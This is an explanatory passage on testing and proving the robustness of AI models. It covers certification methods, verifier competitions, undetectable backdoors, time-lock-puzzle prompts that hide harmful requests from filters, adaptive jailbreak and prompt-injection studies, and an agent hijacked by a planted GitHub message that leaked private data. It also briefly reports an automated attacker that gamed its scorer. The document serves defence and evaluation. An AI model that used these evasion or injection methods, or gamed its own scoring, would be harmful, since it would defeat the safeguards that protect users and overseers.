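The simplest bounding method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values each feature could have after an attack. It uses these ranges to calculate the range of every unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no allowed change can alter the answer.

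The calculated ranges are often too wide. Suppose a feature has the value 0.5 and an attacker can change it by up to 0.1, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A tiny network copies the feature into two units, a and b, and blocks the input if a − b + 0.15 is above zero. Since a and b are always equal, the output is always 0.15 and the network always blocks the input. But the interval method treats a and b as if they could vary independently. The lowest output it calculates is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.15 = −0.05, so it cannot certify that the input will always be blocked.

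Exact verifiers solve this by splitting the problem into cases. If the feature is between 0.4 and 0.5, the lowest output is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.05, and it is the same between 0.5 and 0.6. The output is therefore above zero in both cases, which completes the proof. In larger networks, the cases are often combinations of units being on or off, and 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verifiers use approximate bounds to rule out many cases at once. Even so, an exact verifier's running time can grow exponentially in the worst case, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

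Another kind of bound limits how fast the output can change. If a score f(x) changes by at most K for each unit of distance that the input moves, the answer stays the same within a distance of |f(x)|/K. The smallest such K is the network's Lipschitz constant. Finding it exactly is also computationally hard, according to *LiST* (2026), so designers usually multiply the layers' constants instead. For an ordinary network, the product can be far too high to be useful. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this by building a network from operations that never increase distances, so each layer's constant is at most 1, and so is the product.

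### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing wraps an existing classifier in a vote:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

The result is certified up to a distance R:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning class, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because a normal variable is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90% of the time. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

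The formula works because moving the input moves the cloud of noisy copies with it. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes cannot change much. In this example, a change of length 0.3 could cut the winner's share from 90% to about 75% at worst. A change of 0.64 could cut it to 50%, and the runner-up might then tie.

R measures the total change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, a radius of 0.64 covers changing about 27,000 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image by one brightness level each, which people would not notice. But turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which is well outside the radius, so the certificate does not cover even a very small sticker.

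Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a real network, so testers estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower limit. The certificate therefore holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. If σ = 0.5 and all of 1,000 copies receive the same answer, a tester can be 99.9% confident that pA is above 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23. If 100,000 copies all receive the same answer, the radius rises to only about 1.9. At 99.9% confidence, a million certificates could include about 1,000 false ones.

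Smoothing works with almost any classifier, but most do badly on noisy pictures. Developers can use a denoiser to clean each picture before classifying it. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), diffusion models have produced the best results as denoisers, though they misestimate the amount of noise, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

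Certified accuracy cannot be higher than accuracy under attack, because a successful attack on an input shows that no valid certificate for it exists. A model's true robust accuracy lies between the two. The table gives both figures where available, along with accuracy on normal images. The first row is the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard, described earlier. AD-CERT is Melis and colleagues' own training method, and they quote the SortNet figures. The CNN-7 row comes from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

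| Test and largest change | Model | Normal images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per pixel | RobustBench leader | 93.6% | 75.28% | Not given |
| Same | AD-CERT's teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| Same | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Same | SortNet | 54.84% | Not given | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels per pixel | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
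| Same | CNN-7 | 83.54% | Not given | 66.04% |
| ImageNet, total change of 0.14 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | Not given | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, total change of 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | Not given | 22.4% |

At eight levels, a buyer who insists on proof would have to accept a model that misclassifies about 45% of normal images. The RobustBench leader gets many more images right, with or without an attack, but its measured robust accuracy of 75.28% is only an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack could lower the measurement. AD-CERT's robust accuracy is much lower but known to within one percentage point.

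Much of the difference comes from training. Adversarial training responds only to the attacks it finds, while certified training reduces an upper bound on the damage, usually calculated with intervals. AD-CERT combines the two. A student network learns to respond to attacked images the way an adversarially trained teacher responds to normal ones, while a second term in the training formula favors good interval bounds.

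The teacher's certified accuracy of about zero is based on only ten images. Melis and colleagues spent up to 1,000 seconds trying to certify each one and failed on all of them. The same happened with all five of their teachers, including one that read 98.97% of handwritten digits correctly under attack. That teacher may be very robust, but its structure makes its robustness too hard to prove.

### How large a network can be verified?

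The best evidence on size comes from the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. Its organisers ran 13 verification programs on standard hardware. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a set of possible inputs and a property to prove. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows the best program's result on some of the problems.

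| Network | Parameters | Values that can vary | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |

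How hard a network is to verify depends on how many values an attacker can change, as well as on how many parameters it has. A generator with tens of millions of parameters can be manageable when only five values vary, while an image classifier a fraction of that size is difficult when every pixel can vary. The two sets of image-classification problems leave out images that a simple method could certify, so verifiers would settle a larger share of ordinary images than of the images in these sets.

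Whether a large network can be certified also depends on its design. The largest version of LipNeXt has two billion parameters, and certifying it requires no search through cases because the guarantee is built into its layers. Smoothing also avoids the search because it uses only a classifier's outputs. General-purpose verifiers can handle only networks far smaller than a modern language model. For example, the transformers in the competition's image-classification problems had at most 76,000 parameters.

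Verifiers can also contain bugs. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result in the main track, and NeuralSAT gave 94. The second-placed program, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their calculations, so a result very close to the boundary may differ between the proof and the running network. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to make verifiers produce proofs.

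### Why a certificate does not make a system secure

A system may still be insecure even if its model has been certified as robust. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, warn that today's certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security".

They mainly argue that a certificate shows whether an answer can change, not whether it is correct. A classifier that labels every file harmless would receive a certificate for every file. More realistically, an attacker may alter a hostile file until a detector labels it harmless, and the altered file may then receive its own certificate. The defender sees only the altered file and cannot tell from the certificate that the label is wrong.

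This is a strong objection to treating a certificate as a sign that an input is safe, but a weaker one to certified accuracy measured on clean, correctly labelled examples. If 40% of hostile files are correctly detected and certified, an attacker who starts with one of those files and stays within the budget will fail. Certified accuracy is therefore useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a detector, even if the certificate for each new file is not.

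Certificates also often don't cover the changes that attackers make. A rotated sign or a sticker may be far outside the budget even though a person would still read the sign correctly. A certificate for one measure of size may guarantee little under another. For the 224 by 224 image, a total radius of 0.64 guarantees safety only up to about 0.4 brightness levels if the attacker changes every value by the same amount. In the competition, verifiers settled 99 of 100 problems about movements of an indoor robot's camera, but the movements were tiny, for instance a hundredth of a millimetre.

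Robustness is also difficult to prove for systems that process language. The sentence classifiers in the competition work on lists of numbers that a separate language model produces from text. For each sentence, the designers generated rewordings with the same meaning and drew the smallest box around the resulting numbers. Verifiers then checked whether the classifier gave the right answer everywhere in the box. They proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A proof doesn't cover the language model, and an attacker's new wording could fall outside the box.

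Some certified models abstain when an input is too close to a boundary between classes. This prevents some wrong answers, but an attacker can try to cause abstentions instead. If a bank's fraud screen sends every abstention to an analyst, criminals could flood the analysts with unclear payments. Attackers can also use methods the certificate doesn't cover, such as poisoning the training data or stealing the model. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker can use a published radius to rule out nearby changes that won't work, so operators should show certificates only to people they trust.

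### Where proofs already help

Defenders of certification reply that a partial guarantee is better than none. Cullen and colleagues accept this but fear that buyers will hear "guarantee" and neglect other protection. A vendor could reduce this risk by stating the attack budget that the proof assumes and the attacks it doesn't cover.

The defenders' best examples are small controllers with few inputs. The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers describing two aircraft and recommend a turn. Engineers can state a property of these networks over a whole range of flight situations instead of a small region around one example. Three verifiers settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem, whereas some of the original checks had taken days or never finished. They proved the property in 139 problems and found violations in the other 47, so an engineer would know which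 situations to examine.

In other competition problems, verifiers had to prove or disprove that a controller would keep a system safe starting from any state within set limits. Three verifiers settled all 12, proving six and disproving six. Two also settled 80 problems about the stability of a flying drone, 68 of them with proofs. But the drone's motion was represented by a small neural network that approximates the physics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the approximation does.

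An attacker who sends false positions to a collision-avoidance system could still make it respond, correctly, to an aircraft that isn't there, because proofs about the controller don't verify its sensor data. The proofs do remove one source of failure, so engineers can concentrate their testing on the sensors and on situations the proofs don't cover.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Some limits on certification come from the data. Suppose two inputs need different answers. A model that is correct on both cannot be certified around each to a radius of half the distance between them or more, because the point halfway between them would have to receive both answers.

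This argument assumes that inputs from different classes lie close together compared with the budget. That may be true of loan applicants with nearly identical records, but it is true much less often of photographs of dogs and lorries. The argument therefore does not by itself explain the accuracy that robust image models lose. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), designers of networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant can choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness by adjusting a setting in the training formula.

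### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Accuracy tests cannot reveal a backdoor that is inactive on the test data, however the answers are analysed, as Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. They compare a sound model with a copy that also gives weight to a feature whose value is always zero in the test data. The two models give identical answers on every test case, so a monitor that uses only those answers will flag the copy no more often than it wrongly flags the sound model.

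The theorem assumes that testers see only answers to normal inputs. They might do better by examining the model's internal weights or trying unusual inputs. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that neither is certain to work. One of their backdoors is triggered only by inputs that contain a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If such signatures cannot be forged, no efficient tester without the key can find an input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. Someone who reads the model's code might notice the signature check. But for one way of training a model, the researchers also built a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with all the weights and training data, assuming that a certain mathematical problem is hard.

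Both constructions require a dishonest person to train or alter the model, so they give a hospital or an army reason to care who trained its model, but not to suspect every model. Certificates can offer some protection. If a verifier proves that no change within the budget alters the answer for an input, the proof also rules out any secret trigger that fits within the budget. But it may be impossible to find a certificate for a model with a backdoor, or even for an honestly trained one.

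### The limits of filters

Many companies place a filter in front of a language model to block harmful prompts. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no fast filter can do this reliably. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve.

To make a time-lock puzzle, a sender multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n. The solution is r^(2^t) mod n, where r is a random number and t sets the difficulty. Anyone who does not know the primes has to start with r and square about t times, one step after another. The sender can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

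In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The attacker then generates an innocent-looking prompt, replacing the random choices a text generator normally makes with the puzzle and the encrypted request, so that the prompt's wording encodes both. The model recovers them from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

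The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are slow to solve, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the model is built to decode such prompts. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model may be contrived, but defend the result by pointing out that attacks on cryptography have often begun as artificial examples. In a second version of the result, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and even filters that can run for much longer fail.

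They prove a similar result for filters that check the model's answers, including filters more powerful than the model. That proof also constructs its own standard of harm, under which an answer is harmful because of a message hidden in its wording. It shows that harm can be impossible to recognise in principle, but the harm in most answers that companies try to block, such as instructions for a weapon, is not hidden in this way.

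Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come only from filters outside the model. Developers can still train the model to refuse, or build monitors that read its internal workings. The theorems also do not rule out guarantees based on restricting what an agent can do. A filter may still stop most real attackers, since the proof concerns whether some undetectable prompt exists, not how often people will find one.

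*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes a broader claim, adapting Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that harmful prompts can evade any set of rules. The proof shows that, for some harmful prompts, a checker cannot prove a true statement about how long a program must be to produce them. But a filter can block a prompt without proving that statement, so the proof does not establish that every filter lets a harmful prompt through. For example, a filter that blocked everything would be useless, but no harmful prompt would evade it. Vassilev also notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding prompts that evade the rules, and recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules.

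## How can a claim of robustness be tested?

Verification programs cannot yet handle networks as large as the language models behind chatbots and AI agents, so most evidence about the robustness of these models comes from attacking them. The easiest method is a static test, in which testers run a fixed list of known attacks and count how many succeed. In an adaptive test, they design attacks to beat the particular defence and often revise them after each failure. Some defences do very well in static tests but fail almost completely in adaptive ones.

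### The defender moves first

Developers usually know the published attacks when they build a defence, and have often trained the system on them. Attackers can study the finished defence and design new attacks against it. A static test misses these attacks because it uses a fixed list that predates the defence.

Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows how a system works. Auguste Kerckhoffs set out this principle for military ciphers in 1883. Designs leak, and outsiders can often work them out by probing the system, so a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

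*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) shows how much the choice of test can matter. The researchers tried to make a language model comply with 100 harmful requests, with and without a defence. The table shows how many requests succeeded.

| Attacker | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of prompts | 33 | 11 |
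| Adapts to the model's replies, with up to ten attempts | 72 | 48 |
| Never sees the model's replies | 70 | 41 |

The defence cut successful attacks by two-thirds in the static test, but by only a third against the adaptive attacker. The attacker who never saw a reply did nearly as well as the adaptive one, which suggests much of the difference came from trying new attacks rather than learning why earlier ones had failed.

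### Image defences that failed

Image-classifier researchers learned about adaptive attacks through many failures. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. A year later, they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked by obscuring the model's gradients, and the team broke six of those completely and the other partly.

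Rounding shows how a defence can obscure gradients without making a model robust. Suppose a program rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before passing the image to the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The classifier may still be as fragile as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, and this is often accurate enough for the attack to work.

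In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences, although the people who proposed them had generally tried to test them against attacks tailored to each defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes similar failures among defences against poisoning and backdoors. Adversarial training has held up better when it searches for new attacks throughout training.

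Researchers can test image models with projected gradient descent (PGD) and similar methods, which are reliable and need little computation. Nasr and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for text. Automated attacks on language models are slow and need careful tuning, and skilled people often do better. Many researchers have therefore tested their defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or on general-purpose attacks run with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

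### The 12-defence study

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published adaptive attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

All the attacks followed the same cycle. The attacker proposes some text, scores how well it works, selects the most promising versions, and uses them to propose better ones. The team carried out this cycle in four ways:

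- Gradient methods calculate which words to replace. The team used them against only one defence, because they are unreliable on text.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to attack. For each task, the model had 32 sessions of five attempts, and saw the defended system's response each time.
- In evolutionary search, one language model rewrites earlier attacks and another rates the results from 1 to 10. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario.
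- People wrote attacks by hand in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the best automated result for each defence, or the result on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the four filters.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
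| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI | Screens text with a separate model | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate model | 94% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a separate model | 90% |
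| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | 100% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

These figures come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but they show how little the original results had established. For example, MetaSecAlign's originally reported attack success rate was 2% on a static benchmark.

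The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about how it works, and 95% of the time with a full description. Keeping MELON secret therefore gave some protection, but much less than its original test suggested.

In 29 scenarios that both the contest participants and the automated search attempted, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people worked separately and the search had only one run per scenario. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, one beat the search by succeeding in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

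Later studies support the main finding. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well in static tests on a small model, but that adaptive attacks on such defences succeeded up to 50% of the time. *PIArena* (2026) found that its adaptive attack did much better than static ones against nearly all defences.

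Some of the 12 defences were useful. With GPT-5 Mini as the underlying model, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 72% to 54%, while Spotlighting did not reduce it. Results can vary greatly between searches, so these gains are uncertain. Nasr and colleagues also recommend filters as one part of a larger defence, because filters stop unsophisticated attackers. They left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, since most of the attacks could not have worked against those.

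### Is it fair to assume ample computing power?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They argue that a defence that a cluster of ordinary AI chips can break in a day is not secure in the way good encryption is.

Apruzzese and colleagues, who want threat models to include the attacker's money, time and skill, would have reason to object. A phisher who can make a living with decades-old tricks is unlikely to train a language model to attack a mail filter. For a defender who faces only such people, a defence that takes a lot of money, time or skill to break may be good enough.

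But most of the successful searches in the 12-defence study were short, with a median of 13 to 110 queries before the first success, depending on the model and defence. An amateur with a script could send that many. The more demanding assumption was that attackers could query the defended system repeatedly, and that those attacking filters could see how confident the filter was.

An operator who hides these scores and suspends an account after a few suspicious messages would make the same search harder. This protection is weaker for a product on general sale, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it. It is therefore fair to assume that the attacker has ample resources when the product is widely sold or the target is worth a lot of money. For a private system with few users, a test that realistically limits the attacker's access would be more informative.

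### How to read a success rate

An attack success rate means little unless the number of attempts is also known. In the human contest, only 0.2 to 0.3% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini when it used Prompt Sandwiching. The automated search, which could make up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded against the same model and defence in 69% of its scenarios. A buyer facing persistent attackers would need the second figure, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise the first.

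The attacker's skill also affects the result. An open contest attracts many beginners, whose failures lower the average success rate, so the best participant's result is usually more useful to a defender than the average. A report should state what the attackers knew, what feedback they received, and how much time and money they could spend.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. They often use a language model as the judge, and it may wrongly count an answer as a success when the answer starts helpfully but contains nothing harmful. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) had five models from different companies check every apparent success and required four of them to agree. In one set of attacks, only 15.5% of the apparent successes passed this check. Judges can also miss harmful answers. In a jailbreak study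 by FAR.AI, an automatic judge missed 23.6% of those that people had identified in a sample.

Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If each attack has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If none of 300 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. Testers would need about 3,000 failed attacks in a row to lower that limit to 0.1%.

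The trials must be independent and must resemble the attacks the system will face. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups with an automated attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter written in ordinary code, which checked the model's answers for secrets, let none through in 15,000 attacks. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.02% on the leak rate. The real limit is less certain because one program generated the attacks and based new ones on old ones. A different attacker might use attacks that this program would not generate.

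### A score of 0.00%

In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, an automatic check replaces the user's approval of each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5. But later in August 2026, the security researcher wunderwuzzi reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that he had hijacked the same agent in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts.

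If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But repeated runs of one scenario often end the same way. If ten runs of a scenario provided no more information than one, the effective sample was 72 and the limit was about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those tested. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas wunderwuzzi designed an attack for the system under test.

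The researcher's sample was much smaller, with three versions of the attack run five times each, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. The sample is therefore poor evidence of how often the attack works, but good evidence that the rate is not close to zero. A few repeatable successes can disprove a claim of near-perfect robustness that even hundreds of failed attacks could not prove.

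Wunderwuzzi described the results as "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed. In the researcher's paraphrase, the company called auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort check behind it.

Anthropic's post also reports a test of the automatic check by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions, and the check missed 12% of them. Anthropic then improved the check, and when Apollo retested it, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, it missed 7%. Apollo tested the check by itself, while Trajectory Labs tested it together with a model that had its own resistance to attack, so the 0.00% figure alone gives a misleading picture of how reliable the check is.

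### Cost to break

Another way to measure robustness is to estimate what an attacker would have to spend. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared four leading models this way in July 2026. The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as techniques that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field. They used 360 requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

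The team started with 67 known techniques, such as role-play and encoded text, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per field, and kept testing it only if it worked on at least half.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average spending per jailbreak found at random |
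|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise made a great difference. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's.

The average in the last column is the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find just one and confirm that it is reliable:

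cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

The estimate assumes a quick check of each combination on eight requests, then a full check on 103 for those that do well. It also counts near-identical jailbreaks as less than one discovery each. In four of the fields, the estimated cost was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either model.

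The choice of method can change the result a lot. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's public summary, prices a cyber jailbreak for Grok at $24. The estimate for an attacker who wants one confirmed cyber jailbreak is $206. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

Timm and colleagues used the 3/n rule to set a minimum cost for finding a jailbreak where they had found none. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share that would work is probably below 0.3%. An attacker drawing from the same pool would need to try more than 300 on average. They calculated that finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol this way would cost more than $14,200, if one exists. The minimum is the same for both models, so it does not show which is more robust.

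A cost in dollars is useful because a defender can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. A thief would not spend $14,000 to steal $500, but a terrorist group might spend far more than $14,000 on help with a weapon. Attackers can also share a jailbreak or use it many times, which lowers the cost of each use.

The study's main weakness is that it used only static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the model's replies because of the expense, although they say these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. A defender can therefore learn little from their minimum cost about an expert who adapts. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* reports that researchers have found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that makes it help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI itself says that finding no jailbreak does not certify a model as safe.

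### Automated attackers and old benchmarks

Programs can carry out adaptive attacks on a larger scale than people can. Franco used open models without safety training to attack three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests, without human help. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
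| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| A search guided by the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

A test that used only fixed disguises would have made Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 look almost perfect. Fable 5 had also withstood every attack in FAR.AI's study. That is consistent with Franco's result, because Franco counted success on any single request across a much wider range of harms, while FAR.AI looked for techniques that worked on most requests in a dangerous field.

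Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5, the model it replaced. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacking model, which may explain part of the difference.

Automated attackers are practical to rerun after every update, and OpenAI's GPT-Red, described earlier, shows how strong they can become. But they may learn to satisfy the scoring program instead of beating the defence. Against StruQ, Nasr and colleagues' attacker learned to earn a high score by repeating a word until the model echoed it, which did not measure the defence's robustness. The team therefore checked all its successful attacks by hand.

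*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that developers can train on the prompts in public benchmarks, which raises a model's score without making it more robust. It cites a study that found most public benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately.

An old benchmark may also be too easy to show whether a defence works. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a static attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no added defence, so any defence would have seemed to work. The Trajectory Labs test had the same weakness. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average 0.09% of the time without auto mode's check and 0.00% with it, a difference far too small to show how much the check contributed.

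### Independent testing

Developers have good reasons to test their own models, since they know them best and can fix what they find. But they also want good results and may miss attacks that an outsider would try. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, ranked the three versions of GPT-5.6 in opposite orders. An outside company can correct for some of these problems, but it is less independent if the developer pays for the test, chooses its scope and decides what to publish.

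Government institutes do not sell the models they test, and developers may give them access the public lacks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute used the time his team needed to break a model as a rough measure of its robustness. He said some safeguards were improving considerably but all were still vulnerable. Both findings would be hard to see in a pass-or-fail report.

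Outside testers also lack time. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and larger tests are becoming too expensive. If a team finds nothing in three days, the result applies to an attacker willing to spend about three days. Comparing the model with an earlier one that withstood three weeks of testing would be misleading.

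Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system, because a real attacker may eventually learn the same details. Academic researchers can help by publishing their code and giving others an easy way to attack their defences.

### What a credible claim contains

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to sort its email. A useful claim from the vendor might read as follows:

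*An attacker who can send email to the hospital, but has no account on its systems, tries to make the agent disclose patient data. Two outside teams with full knowledge of the defences attacked the agent for four weeks, in 300 scenarios with up to 100 attempts in each. No scenario ended in disclosure, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 1% for scenarios of this kind. The agent completed 94% of ordinary tasks with the defences and 95% without them. This claim expires after six months, or earlier if the model, its instructions or its tools change.*

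The hospital can see from the threat model that the test does not cover a dishonest employee, or an attacker who wants to delete appointments instead of stealing data. The claim is based on the number of scenarios rather than all 30,000 possible attempts, because attempts in the same scenario are not independent. The agent's figures for ordinary tasks show that it did not become secure by refusing to do its job.

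The 1% limit still depends on how well the scenarios represent real attacks, which can't be calculated. The hospital could ask the teams how they chose the scenarios, what they tried without success and what they ran out of time to try. If the teams found successful attacks along the way, the vendor should report them and say whether it retested the repaired system with new attacks.

A claim of robustness needs an expiry date because both the system and the attacks change. Robustness can get worse from one version to the next, as Fable 5.1's results show. In the test by Trajectory Labs, OpenAI's competing coding agent let through 5.83% of the attacks, but OpenAI had released a new version of its safeguard by the time Anthropic published the figure.

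## How can a system be dependable when its model can be fooled?

No current test or proof shows that attackers can never fool a large language model. Willison (2025) calls 99% detection a failing grade in security in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. An organisation that wants to use a model in a critical role can assume that some attacks will succeed and design the rest of the system to limit the damage.

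### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, describes an attack on an agent that had far more permissions than it needed. The agent was reading messages about a public software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. One message told it to copy data from private projects into the public one, and it did so, because its access token covered every project. An agent with access only to the public project would have had no private data to copy. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it may take there.

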